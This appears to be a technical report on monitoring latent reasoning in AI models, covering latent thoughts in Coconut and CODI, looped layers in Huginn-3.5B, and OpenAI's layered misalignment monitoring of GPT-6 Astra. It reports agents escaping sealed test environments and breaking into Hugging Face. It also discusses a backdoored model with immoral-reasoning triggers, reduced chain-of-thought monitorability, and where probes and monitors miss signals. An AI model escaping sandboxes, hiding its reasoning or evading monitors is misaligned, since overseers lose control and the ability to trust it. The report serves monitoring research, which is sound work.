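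In one of the arithmetic problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The standard solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the thoughts of Coconut on GPT-2, the top three words for the first thought included 3 and 10, and the top word for the second was 30. The top three for the fourth included 5 and 8, and the top word for the fifth was 40. The top three for the sixth included 30 again. The model's activation after the sixth thought had 70 as its top word, which was also the model's answer.

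The Carmen example is unusually clear. Projection can show only ideas that fit in a single token, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to treat "5" as 0.5. Words for operations such as adding or multiplying rarely appeared. Projection always returns a ranked list, even if the activation doesn't closely resemble any word. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that Coconut's thoughts lie far from the vectors the model uses for ordinary words.

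### Thoughts the models can do without

Before decoding a latent thought, it makes sense to check whether the model's answer depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe forced the models to answer after zero to five thoughts and recorded how many it took for the answer to stop changing. They also ran all six steps but replaced each thought with the average thought for that position, which removes anything specific to the question.

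| Model | Arithmetic accuracy | Share of thoughts needed, arithmetic | Share of thoughts needed, ProsQA | Change in arithmetic accuracy with average thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 | 33.1% | 69% | 0% | −26.0 points |
| CODI on GPT-2 | 42.2% | 54% | 4% | −31.5 points |
| Coconut on Llama | 35.7% | 23% | 0% | −5.8 points |
| CODI on Llama | 56.0% | 38% | 1% | −25.0 points |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without their latent steps, and replacing those steps with average ones changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98 percent of their written steps on the same puzzles.

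Coconut's high scores on ProsQA therefore seem to come from its training. To check this, the researchers trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent steps, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic puzzles, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of answering directly. On arithmetic, it scored from 5.9 points better to 2.4 points worse than answering directly, and written reasoning beat it by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained only to answer after latent steps may depend on them for arithmetic, but they don't seem to add much ability.

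PrOntoQA may not require much reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can get every puzzle right by always moving to the category that belongs to the most other categories, which is also the one the prompt mentions most often.

These results weaken Hao and colleagues' interpretation that the model keeps several branches of a search open as it solves the Alex puzzle. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think that if Hao and colleagues had made the interrupted model answer immediately, instead of letting it continue in words, they would have found that it didn't need the latent steps. The model could still be searching while it processes the question, or during latent steps that it doesn't need. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found a parallel search in models trained from scratch to reason in latent steps, but not in models adapted from ordinary ones.

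Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, got similar results with their own GPT-2 models. Removing all the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy on the ProsQA logic puzzles only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent, but lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 35.7 to 7.7 percent. They also warn against sorting thoughts into used and unused, because even on the logic puzzles they could change some of Coconut's answers by greatly amplifying certain directions in its thoughts.

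An auditor can automate the early-stopping test, and it takes little compute. Each question needs six shortened runs, which can share the original pass over the prompt. If the answers never change, the auditor has little reason to put more work into decoding the latent thoughts, and might learn more from the activations at the prompt tokens.

### Looking for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited their decoding experiments to GSM8k-Aug because the thoughts mattered only for arithmetic. They first wrote a program to check whether a model's thoughts contained the standard solution.

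The program keeps the ten highest-scoring words from each projection and works backwards. For Carmen's problem, it starts with the last step, 30 + 40 = 70, and looks for 30 and 40 in the thoughts before the answer. It then looks for 10 and 3 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. If it finds every number in a possible order, it counts the solution as found. The search needs no extra passes through the model, and nobody has to interpret the output.

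For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the standard solution in 54 percent of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65 percent, and letting the program take starting numbers from the question raised it to 93 percent. The latent steps of the other three models mostly held intermediate results, not the numbers from the question. For these models, the program found solutions for 65 to 71 percent of correct answers with the question's numbers and only 8 to 17 percent without them.

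With ten words per thought, some of these matches could be luck. To check, the researchers gave the program five solutions of the same length from unrelated problems. It found at least one of them in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, so chance explains little of the result.

Some failures came from the method rather than the model. In a problem about three people's crabs, the standard solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model seems to have added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared and the program reported no solution.

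The program found longer solutions less often. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate fell from 99 percent for two-step solutions to 38 percent for five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it fell from 85 to 20 percent. Six thoughts may be too few to hold five separate steps, or the model may combine steps in ways the program can't recognise. Liang and Pan, whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, found that CODI didn't represent some of the intermediate results in tasks with three or more steps.

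When a model answered wrongly, the program found a correct solution in 24 to 36 percent of cases, usually alongside a wrong one that scored higher. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. Coconut's thoughts contained 40, the correct total of the payments, and then 140, its wrong answer. It had apparently added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting. The projection was about as informative about this mistake as written working would have been.

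Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that finding the right numbers doesn't prove that the model used them. Readable numbers in the thought positions also don't show that the latent steps produced them. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model whose thoughts were fixed, learned vectors, with no activation fed back from one step to the next. Projection recovered intermediate results from the control model more often than from CODI, although the control model's arithmetic accuracy was only 26 percent, compared with CODI's 42 percent.

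### Searching without an answer key

A monitor in deployment wouldn't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a second program that uses the projections to propose steps and then tests those steps by changing the question.

The demonstration uses CODI with Llama. In the problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, so the total is (22 + 17) × 10 = 390. The program goes through the thoughts in order and treats the highest-scoring whole number in each as the result of a step. For the third thought, this number is 17. The program then looks for ways to get 17 from the available numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and finds two: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.

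To choose between them, it edits the question and runs the model again:

- If Ali has 23 medals, both candidates predict that 17 will become 18, and it does.
- If Izzy has 6 fewer medals, 22 − 6 predicts 16 and 6 + 22 − 10 predicts 18. The thought shows 16.
- If the 10 becomes 20, 5 + 22 − 20 predicts 7. The thought still shows 17.

After one more edit, 22 − 5 has passed all three tests, while 5 + 22 − 10 has passed one. The program confirms 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth thought in the same way, then confirms 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, where that equation passes two of three tests. Finally, it works back from 390 and joins the steps into a solution.

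The edits are stronger evidence than finding the right numbers in a list, because they show that the thought changes with the question as the proposed step predicts. They still don't show that the model's answer depends on the thought. The order of the steps is also uncertain. In the Ali problem, 39 ranked first in the second thought, before 17 ranked first in any thought. The program continued without being able to explain this.

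For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found and verified a complete solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84 percent when it had to pass two, and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The 93 percent figure deserves little weight, because the wrong candidate in the Ali problem also passed one test. The rate was up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama, which puts it below half on at least one of these standards. Coconut on Llama also lost only 5.8 points of accuracy when its latent thoughts were replaced with average ones, so it may do much of its arithmetic outside them.

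The program verified a solution for only a minority of wrong answers. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate was up to 62 points lower than for correct answers. An auditor could therefore treat a failed search as a sign that an answer is unreliable. But it wouldn't show her what went wrong, and wrong answers are often the ones she most wants explained.

### Counting the reruns

The Ali problem took at least twelve reruns: six to test the two candidates for 17, three for 39 and three for 390. If each rerun goes through all six thoughts, it takes one pass over the question and six more for the latent steps, so explaining the answer takes at least 84 passes. Producing it originally took seven, plus a few to write it out. The reruns are independent, so an operator can run them in parallel, and some edits serve more than one candidate. Building the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt takes about 2,350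 backward passes and then an analyst's time, so the twelve reruns take little compute by comparison, and they need no human labour.

A failed search costs more than a successful one, because the program tests every candidate before giving up. The number of candidates also grows quickly. At each thought, the available numbers include up to k from the words kept at one earlier position, one from each of t earlier thoughts, and q from the question. With

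M = k + t + q,

there are at most 4M² ways to combine two numbers and 16M³ ways to combine three, if order matters and numbers can repeat. After six thoughts, with ten words kept and three numbers in the question, M is 19 and the limit is about 111,000 combinations. Keeping 20 words raises it to 394,000, and having 100 thoughts raises it to 23 million. Over a whole trace, the total grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of thoughts.

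A computer can evaluate 23 million sums in moments, but each sum that matches the observed number becomes a candidate, and only candidates need reruns, three each. If the same share of sums match by chance, the last of 100 thoughts would produce about 200 times as many candidates as the last of six. A better ranking of candidates would help with correct solutions, but not when no candidate is right.

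The program also depends on features of arithmetic that most tasks lack. It needs a small, known set of operations, results that fit in one token, and numbers it can tell apart. Each step must also depend on something in the question that the program can edit. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems met the requirements. The program would not work on a model deciding whether to mislead a user, because there would be no equation for it to try.

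### Larger models, but no more steps

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Coconut and CODI to train models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, again with six thoughts. Training took about 24 hours on eight A100 chips. The models solved between 42 and 62 percent of a standard set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

The researchers tested whether latent thoughts correspond to written reasoning by fitting a linear map between them. For 1,000 problems, they averaged the thoughts that seemed to match each written step and trained the map to predict the activation at the end of that step. The map brought thoughts much closer to the activations from written reasoning, but its output is another activation, which someone still has to interpret. Applying such a map takes 2H² operations per vector, where H is the number of values in an activation. That is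 about 34 million operations if H is 4,096, compared with about a billion for vocabulary projection on Llama-3.1-8B. When Chang and colleagues used vocabulary projection, the top word matched the written step 38 percent of the time.

Chang and colleagues' interventions give only modest support for their conclusion that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. Removing all six thoughts changed 10.7 percent of answers, and replacing them with thoughts from another problem changed 2.5 percent, while swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed 95 percent. Small edits designed to favour the correct answer changed up to 24 percent. So the thoughts can influence the answer, but most answers don't seem to depend on what the thoughts contain.

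*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), which includes larger models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, similarly reports that Coconut's thoughts for different questions become nearly identical after two steps. Projecting these later thoughts would reveal almost nothing about the particular question.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to choose chess moves after four latent thoughts. Before reinforcement learning, 48 percent of its moves were legal, and replacing the thoughts with random noise of the same size did not change this. After reinforcement learning, 58 percent were legal with the thoughts and 60 percent with noise. Removing the thoughts altogether did slightly more damage than noise. Kshirsagar concludes that latent training improved the model's weights and that the content of the thoughts mattered little. The main comparison used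 only 100 positions, but a repeat with 1,000 for the final model also found no significant effect from noise. Training with six thoughts instead reduced legal moves to 19 percent. So the largest of these models used fewer latent steps than GPT-2, and its thoughts were probably not worth decoding.

A linear probe can be used without decoding latent thoughts into readable words. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a GPT-2 version of Coconut on social scenarios with two trigger tokens. The reasoning trigger accompanied immoral reasoning in training but left the final answer moral, and adding the answer trigger made the answer immoral. Ramjee fitted probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the answer trigger, then tested whether they could detect the reasoning trigger on its own, when the model's answers looked almost normal. Accuracy fell steadily from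 89.4 percent at the first thought to 58.3 percent at the sixth, so monitoring only the last thought would have missed most of the signal.

Each probe takes about 1,500 operations per thought, compared with 77 million for a projection. But in both training and testing, the reasoning trigger appeared in every positive example and no negative ones, so the probes may have detected leftover traces of that token rather than immoral reasoning. Those traces would also fade over six steps.

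## Huginn-3.5B: reading a model that loops its layers

Huginn-3.5B does its latent reasoning within every token by running the same four layers many times, whereas Coconut and CODI do theirs in six extra steps before the answer. Geiping and colleagues released Huginn's weights with their paper in February 2025, so other researchers can test their own readouts on it.

The repeated layers, R1 to R4, sit between two opening and two closing layers. Each loop updates a state s using the opening layers' output, e:

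sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

The random starting state, s₀, has a limited effect because e enters every loop. When Geiping and colleagues tried different starting states, the later states followed similar paths. An auditor who replays a transcript without the original random numbers should therefore get similar but not identical activations.

During training, the loop count changed at random from step to step, averaging about 32 and occasionally going much higher. Huginn can therefore run at many loop counts. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, it solved none with one loop and 35 to 42 percent with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It wrote out its reasoning at both settings. Easier tasks needed fewer loops. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage, eight loops brought it close to its best score.

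An earlier training run produced a model that did not use the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were as good with one loop as with 32. An auditor can check for this before decoding anything by comparing the model's results at both settings.

### Looking for an intermediate answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for signs that Huginn solves problems step by step inside its loops. They gave it 2,000 questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and asked for only the answer. It got 19 percent right. They ran the model for 16 loops, which gave them 68 layer outputs to examine.

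To solve 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, a model would first get 6 and then 7. Lu and colleagues converted Huginn's activations into word scores and tracked the rank of each number, where rank 1 is the highest-scoring word. If Huginn worked in steps, 6 should approach rank 1 first and 7 should follow some loops later. They tested this on 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

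Both numbers moved towards the top in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead of the intermediate one, which isn't what we would expect from step-by-step reasoning. The paper also reports that the two numbers swapped places around the sixth loop in most examples. Huginn might have been revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues leave this open.

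The test is small, and some of the 67 correct answers may have been guesses, which wouldn't need an intermediate step. The prompt's examples all had single-digit answers, and a random digit is right about one time in ten.

Extra loops also did little to replace written reasoning. When Lu and colleagues had Huginn answer GSM8K problems without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with four loops to 4.9 percent with 32, then was 4.6 percent with 256. Accuracy with written reasoning was between 25 and 38 percent in the same comparison. The loops seem to help Huginn carry out each written step much more than they help it skip steps. If so, text monitoring can still cover much of Huginn's multi-step reasoning.

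### Two readouts that disagree

Lu and colleagues had two ways to turn an activation into words. They could use vocabulary projection, which applies the output matrix directly, or run the activation through Huginn's closing layers first. The choice made an enormous difference. These are the top five words for one arithmetic question at the sixteenth loop:

| Layer | Output matrix only | Closing layers, then output matrix |
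|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 questions. With the output matrix alone, many of the top words from R1, R2 and R3 were numbers, but almost none from R4 were. With the closing layers, nearly all the top words from R4 were numbers, and almost none from R1 or R2 were.

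The closing layers work on R4, as expected, because R4 is the only repeated layer that feeds them in normal use. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's output looks different from the others because both the closing layers and the next loop have to use it. An auditor who tried only vocabulary projection on R4 could easily have concluded that Huginn wasn't representing any numbers. For the rank test, Lu and colleagues used R3 with the output matrix and R4 with the closing layers.

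### Steps that a readout can miss

Both readouts may be too insensitive to find intermediate steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller looped models on a puzzle with known intermediate answers. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a certain number of steps from a starting node. Their main model has 3.2 million parameters and runs four layers eight times.

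Linear probes found that the intermediate nodes appeared in order, roughly one per loop. Vocabulary projection tracked every step in only one training run for each loop count, while the probes found every step of four-step questions in most runs. Sesodia and colleagues think this difference could partly explain why Lu and colleagues, who didn't train probes, found so little in Huginn. Training may explain the rest, because Huginn trained on ordinary text with a changing loop count, whereas each small model trained on one puzzle with a fixed count.

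The small models also used the states that the probes could read. Sesodia and colleagues copied a state from a run with a different starting node into the original run. When they did this after the second loop, two of the three models always finished the other run's walk and gave its answer. The third did so only when they copied the state in after the sixth loop.

Looping may have made the reasoning easier to follow. In an ordinary 32-layer model that solved the same puzzle, no intermediate nodes appeared until layer 26, and then all of them appeared within five layers.

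But less of the reasoning is readable in other looped models. *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) studied a 30-million-parameter model trained on 2,000 invented facts, using questions that required chaining up to ten of them. The correct answer ranked first on 334 of 340 questions, typically after one loop for questions that needed one fact and four loops for those that needed ten. The intermediate results were not readable through the vocabulary at any loop. A linear probe might have found them, so this shows a limit of the readout and doesn't establish that the model skipped the steps.

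Intermediate results can also appear at a different token from the one an auditor reads. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compared two three-layer looped designs on puzzles that follow a chain of relations. The current result stays at the token where the answer will appear in the design that re-reads the input on every loop, but moves from token to token along the question in the design that reads the input only once. Lu and colleagues read only the last token. Huginn re-reads its input, which supports their choice, but only weakly, because the two small designs also differ in other ways.

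### What it takes to read every loop

The compute for reading every loop depends on the readout. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so applying the output matrix to one activation takes

2 × 5,280 × 65,536 ≈ 0.69 billion operations.

The two closing layers have about 0.75 billion parameters and add 1.5 billion operations, for a total of 2.2 billion. Reading one layer in each of 32 loops this way takes about 70 billion operations per token, compared with 99 billion for the forward pass. The output matrix alone takes 22 billion. The closing layers use attention, so an auditor reading a single token also has to run them on the preceding tokens.

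Some looped models avoid this extra step. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), Ouro-1.4B repeats its whole stack of 24 layers four times and has no separate closing layers. It is also trained to predict from intermediate depths, so the output matrix works on the output of earlier loops after a simple rescaling.

Linear probes take so little compute that an operator could put one on every repeated layer in every loop. For 32 loops that is 128 probes, which together take 1.4 million operations per token, about a thousandth of one percent of the forward pass. But each probe has to be accurate to be useful. Sesodia and colleagues fitted one for each combination of computation stage and question step, or 33 × 8 = 264 probes for eight-step questions. They could do this because the puzzle supplied the correct label for each probe.

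False alarms also need more checking. Gao's minimum for certifying a 5 percent false-alarm rate with 95 percent confidence was 59 independent harmless tasks. To be equally confident about 128 probes at once, a simple correction requires

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 128,

or 153 tasks. Even then, the probes could raise false alarms on different tasks and exceed 5 percent together. An operator could instead set one threshold on the highest of the 128 scores, which brings the minimum back to 59. But a single noisy probe would then push up the threshold for all the others and make them miss more.

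### Moving a probe between loops

An operator would save a lot of this work if one probe could cover several loops. In Huginn, the state after the eighth loop doesn't depend on how many loops follow, so given the same text and random start, a probe on that loop gets the same input whether the model stops after 16 loops or 32. A probe on the last loop would get the sixteenth state in the first case and the thirty-second in the other.

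A direct test of whether one probe works across loops would train it on one loop and apply it unchanged to another. Clear published results of this kind are hard to find. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro models, trained a separate probe for each recurrent step. That shows how readable each step is, but not whether one probe would work for all of them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that probes predicting whether Ouro will answer correctly also work on closely related versions of the model without retraining. That would help an operator who updates a model often, but it doesn't show whether a probe transfers between loops.

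Results may not carry over from one looped design to another. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* and treated re-reading the prompt as the key difference between them. Huginn re-reads the prompt on every loop, while Ouro carries it only in the state. An operator would therefore have to test whether a result holds for the model in question, even if a published test on a different model had succeeded.

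The length of the state is one reason a probe might fail to transfer. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters to predict the next word after each of four loops. The models rescale the state to a standard length before predicting a word, so the immediate training signal doesn't depend on its original length. By the fourth loop, the average length had reached about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger one. Without rescaling at the output, it stayed at 44 and 77.

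Huginn rescales its state at the end of every loop, so a linear probe with a threshold chosen for one loop shouldn't raise constant alarms on a later one merely because the state vector has grown longer. That could happen in a model that doesn't rescale, because the probe's weighted sum doubles when the state doubles in length, even if its direction stays the same. An operator can fix this by rescaling each state before scoring it.

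Even a text monitor may need retesting when the loop count changes. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a model openly worked toward the user's guess when it ran four loops, used the guess as a check with six, and reached the same answer with eight without mentioning the guess. This is only one example, and the paper found that a looped model with 3 billion parameters wasn't consistently harder to monitor than comparable ordinary models.

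### Reading only the last loop

Reading only the last loop cuts the number of readouts by a factor of 32. For some properties, the last loop may also be the best one to read. In Ouro, harmful and harmless prompts became easier to separate as the number of loops increased, so a probe for harmful requests might lose little accuracy by ignoring the earlier loops.

For Huginn, though, applying the closing layers and output matrix to the last R4 activation reproduces the model's ordinary word scores, so it gives a monitor no information that isn't already available from the output. Finding more would require a probe or some other tool.

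The last loop may also no longer contain information about the earlier steps. In the main model of Sesodia and colleagues, a probe could read a node for about two loops after its signal peaked, before the signal fell below half that peak. On an eight-step question, a monitor that read only the eighth loop would probably find the last few nodes and miss the first ones. Vocabulary projection would miss even more, because the output matrix gave almost no weight to nodes the model had already passed.

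If a larger model considered a harmful option in an early loop and dropped it, the last loop might contain no trace of it. Nobody has shown Huginn doing this. A monitor could avoid missing such an option by probing every few loops instead of only the last, but the gap between probes would have to be shorter than the time a step stays readable, and that time is known only for these small models.

### Stopping once the state has settled

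The other shortcut, used by Geiping and colleagues, is to stop looping when the difference in word probabilities between successive loops falls below a small threshold. This lowered Huginn's score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56. A monitor could use the same rule to decide when to stop reading.

To check the word probabilities, the software has to run the closing layers and output matrix, which takes about 2.2 billion operations, compared with about 3 billion for one loop. If it checks after every loop, stopping early saves compute only for tokens that settle by about loop 18. Comparing the states themselves adds almost no compute, because it takes only a few operations per number.

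But a settled output doesn't always mean the model has finished reasoning. Sharma and Vu's models with very long states looked settled after the first loop because later loops could barely change the state's direction. If a loop moves a state of length 10 sideways by 1, the direction changes by about 6 degrees. The same move changes the direction of a state of length 1,000 by only 0.06 degrees. As a result, the models stopped improving with more loops, yet they would have counted as very efficient under a rule based on the output.

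Lam-Muir also found that the state kept moving after the answer had settled. About 96 percent of that movement, measured by squared distance, was along the state's existing direction, and it had almost no effect on the word scores. This makes it less likely that the extra movement contained hidden reasoning. Sharma and Vu similarly found that undoing the state's growth in length hardly affected predictions. These two studies show that an output-based rule can miss changes in the state, but they provide little evidence that those changes matter.

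Huginn's own behaviour is a better reason for caution. Geiping and colleagues measured how far each state was from the state after 128 loops, and some tokens took much longer to settle than others. Some states moved in orbits, including the one for the "3" in a maths problem about an omelette. Others drifted steadily in one direction, which the model could be using to count loops. A rule based on the state might never stop on these tokens, while a rule based on the output might stop when the output has only briefly stopped changing.

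On an unsafe question, Huginn's states settled especially slowly on the key part, including the word "wrong". Huginn also took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths. A monitor that stops at a fixed early loop might miss more on the text where monitoring matters most, while one that reads until the states settle would need the most readouts on that text. Analysts could use slow settling as a low-compute signal for choosing tokens to examine, but one unsafe question is far too little evidence to build a detector on.

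### Circuits in looped models

No transcoder or attribution graph appears to have been published for a looped language model, so the compute and analyst time needed to make one are unknown. The nearest equivalent is probably *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds transcoders and attribution graphs for image generators. These generators also run the same network repeatedly, gradually turning noise into a picture. The graphs showed influence shifting from the text prompt to the developing image during generation.

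Looping could reduce the compute needed to train the transcoder. Huginn has only eight distinct feed-forward layers, so eight ordinary transcoders might be enough if their training data included every loop. A cross-layer transcoder loses this advantage if it treats each loop as new layers. The features at each layer need a separate set of output weights for that layer and every later one, which means 36 sets for the eight distinct layers and 8,778 for the 132 layers counted across all loops.

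The graph would be much larger either way. With 32 loops, Huginn has 16.5 times as many layer outputs as with one. If each output has the same number of active features, building the graph takes 16.5 times as many backward passes, and each pass covers up to 16.5 times as many layers, so total compute could grow about 270-fold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building a graph takes seconds for an ordinary model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. If a one-loop graph of Huginn took ten seconds, a 32-loop graph could take 45 minutes. An ordinary 132-layer model would have the same problem, and an analyst would still have to interpret either model's graph.

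Researchers have traced circuits in small looped models without a transcoder by swapping activations between runs. In the design that re-reads its input, Liang and colleagues found an internal signal marking which relation the model should apply next. When they replaced a relation's activation with one from after the model had used that relation, the model made the correct next step only 9.4 percent of the time. Adding the signal back restored accuracy to 93.8 percent, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The test covered chains longer than any in training.

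Swaps like these take little compute. Testing each of Huginn's 32 loops at one token would require 32 partial reruns, or about 16 full passes over that token. That comes to 1.6 trillion operations, about a three-hundredth of the earlier estimate for the Dallas graph. But an auditor also needs a second prompt whose intermediate steps differ in a known way, and Liang and colleagues had one only because they designed the puzzles. They also found that their models could reach correct answers without representing every intermediate step, so an auditor might try to swap a step that the model never represented.

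## GPT-6 Astra: monitoring live traffic from a model reported to use recurrent depth

Researchers can examine Huginn's internals because its weights are public, but OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Outsiders know about its architecture only from a leak and a few remarks by OpenAI staff. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an unnamed source. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the model's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

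OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth either. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could run as many as 200 for each token. For example, it could run 100 layers twice, or run 90 layers once and another 10 layers 11 times (90 + 10 × 11 = 200). In both cases a monitor would have at most twice as many activations to read as in GPT-4, whereas Huginn's 32 loops multiply the number by 16.5. But someone fitting a probe to the repeated layers would have two loops to choose from in the first design and 11 in the second.

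Pachocki's figure also implies a limit on how much Astra can compute between one written word and the next. In this example, a calculation that needs more than 200 layers in a row would still require Astra to write down intermediate results. So even if the leak is accurate, Astra probably has to write out much of any long reasoning.

### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published at launch, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from Astra's predecessor. A monitor reading the chain-of-thought therefore catches a smaller share of the model's misbehaviour. Part of the reason is that Astra writes out less of its reasoning. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) describes the model as appearing to do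 less of its thinking out loud.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a review of the system card, says OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor. One read only the inputs and the chain-of-thought, another read the inputs and the model's actions, and a full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in production, read everything. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI says that monitors that see both the chain-of-thought and the actions still work reliably. However, according to a passage quoted by The Stack, Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only actions reportedly did better on Astra than before.

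Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reacted with alarm to the reported recurrence. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises concerns about the loss of written reasoning and the danger that competitors will feel pushed to copy the design. The review treats Astra's recurrence as established but minor.

Korbak says OpenAI believes the drop comes from a jump in intelligence rather than from changes to the architecture or training pressure on the chain-of-thought. Raschka also argues that nothing ties the drop to looping. The review attributes much of the drop to greater ability, but considers it too large for ability alone to explain. Its best evidence is a UK AI Security Institute test of how well models do maths without written reasoning. Astra solved problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, while the review's estimate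 based on Astra's general ability was five to nine minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result.

Looping could have contributed to that jump, but so could other changes, such as training data that now contains many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning, succeeding on 60.9 percent of medium-length chains in a test of this, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. It's less obvious how extra passes through a few layers would produce that improvement.

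OpenAI could settle much of the argument by training matched models with and without the repeated layers. The small looped model mentioned earlier, with 3 billion parameters, wasn't consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones, which slightly favours Korbak and Raschka's explanation. That explanation is more worrying because a developer can remove loops, but if ability alone makes reasoning harder to read, every stronger model will be harder to monitor. Pachocki has written that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

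### Four layers and a person

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as four layers followed by a human response. Misalignment here means behaviour that OpenAI does not intend, such as deceiving people or acting without permission.

Suppose OpenAI is testing an agent in a sealed environment, and the agent starts looking for a way onto the internet. A probe detects a suspicious pattern in the agent's activations and sends the case to a reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's recent work. If the reviewer also flags it, an investigative agent reconstructs the events and checks what the test was meant to allow. A final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs, which could show whether a connection went through, and decides whether to alert a person.

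The table combines details from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A training run here means reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Layer | Input | Trigger | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | Runs automatically | Monitored traffic, except frontier training runs and internal Codex use | Almost none |
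| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, chain-of-thought and tool use | A probe alarm or random selection | Also all frontier training runs and internal Codex use | For those two, the end of a turn or the moment the agent condenses its earlier work |
| 2: investigative agent | Transcripts across the agent's context windows, and the results of code it runs | A flag from the reviewer | Flagged cases | Depends on the case |
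| 3: automated investigation | Transcripts, network logs, system records and past incidents | A case from layer 2 | Training runs, evaluations and internal Codex use | Depends on the case |
| Human response | The evidence collected so far | A high-priority security alert | Any hour for frontier training, business hours for other traffic, no paging for internal Codex use | Usually within 15 minutes, if paging is on |

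Layer 2 has two investigators. One looks for security problems that need someone to step in, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers might want to study. Where layer 3 doesn't apply, the security investigator can alert people directly.

For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI monitors every training run, every evaluation and every setting where the model has tools, according to Diario TI. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools.

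Leaving some activity unmonitored can matter more than having a weak detector. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI ran this replay itself after studying the incident, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

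A real case in September is better evidence. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But this is one success, and nobody can count the incidents the monitors missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and Diario TI notes that the October post gives no numerical detection rates.

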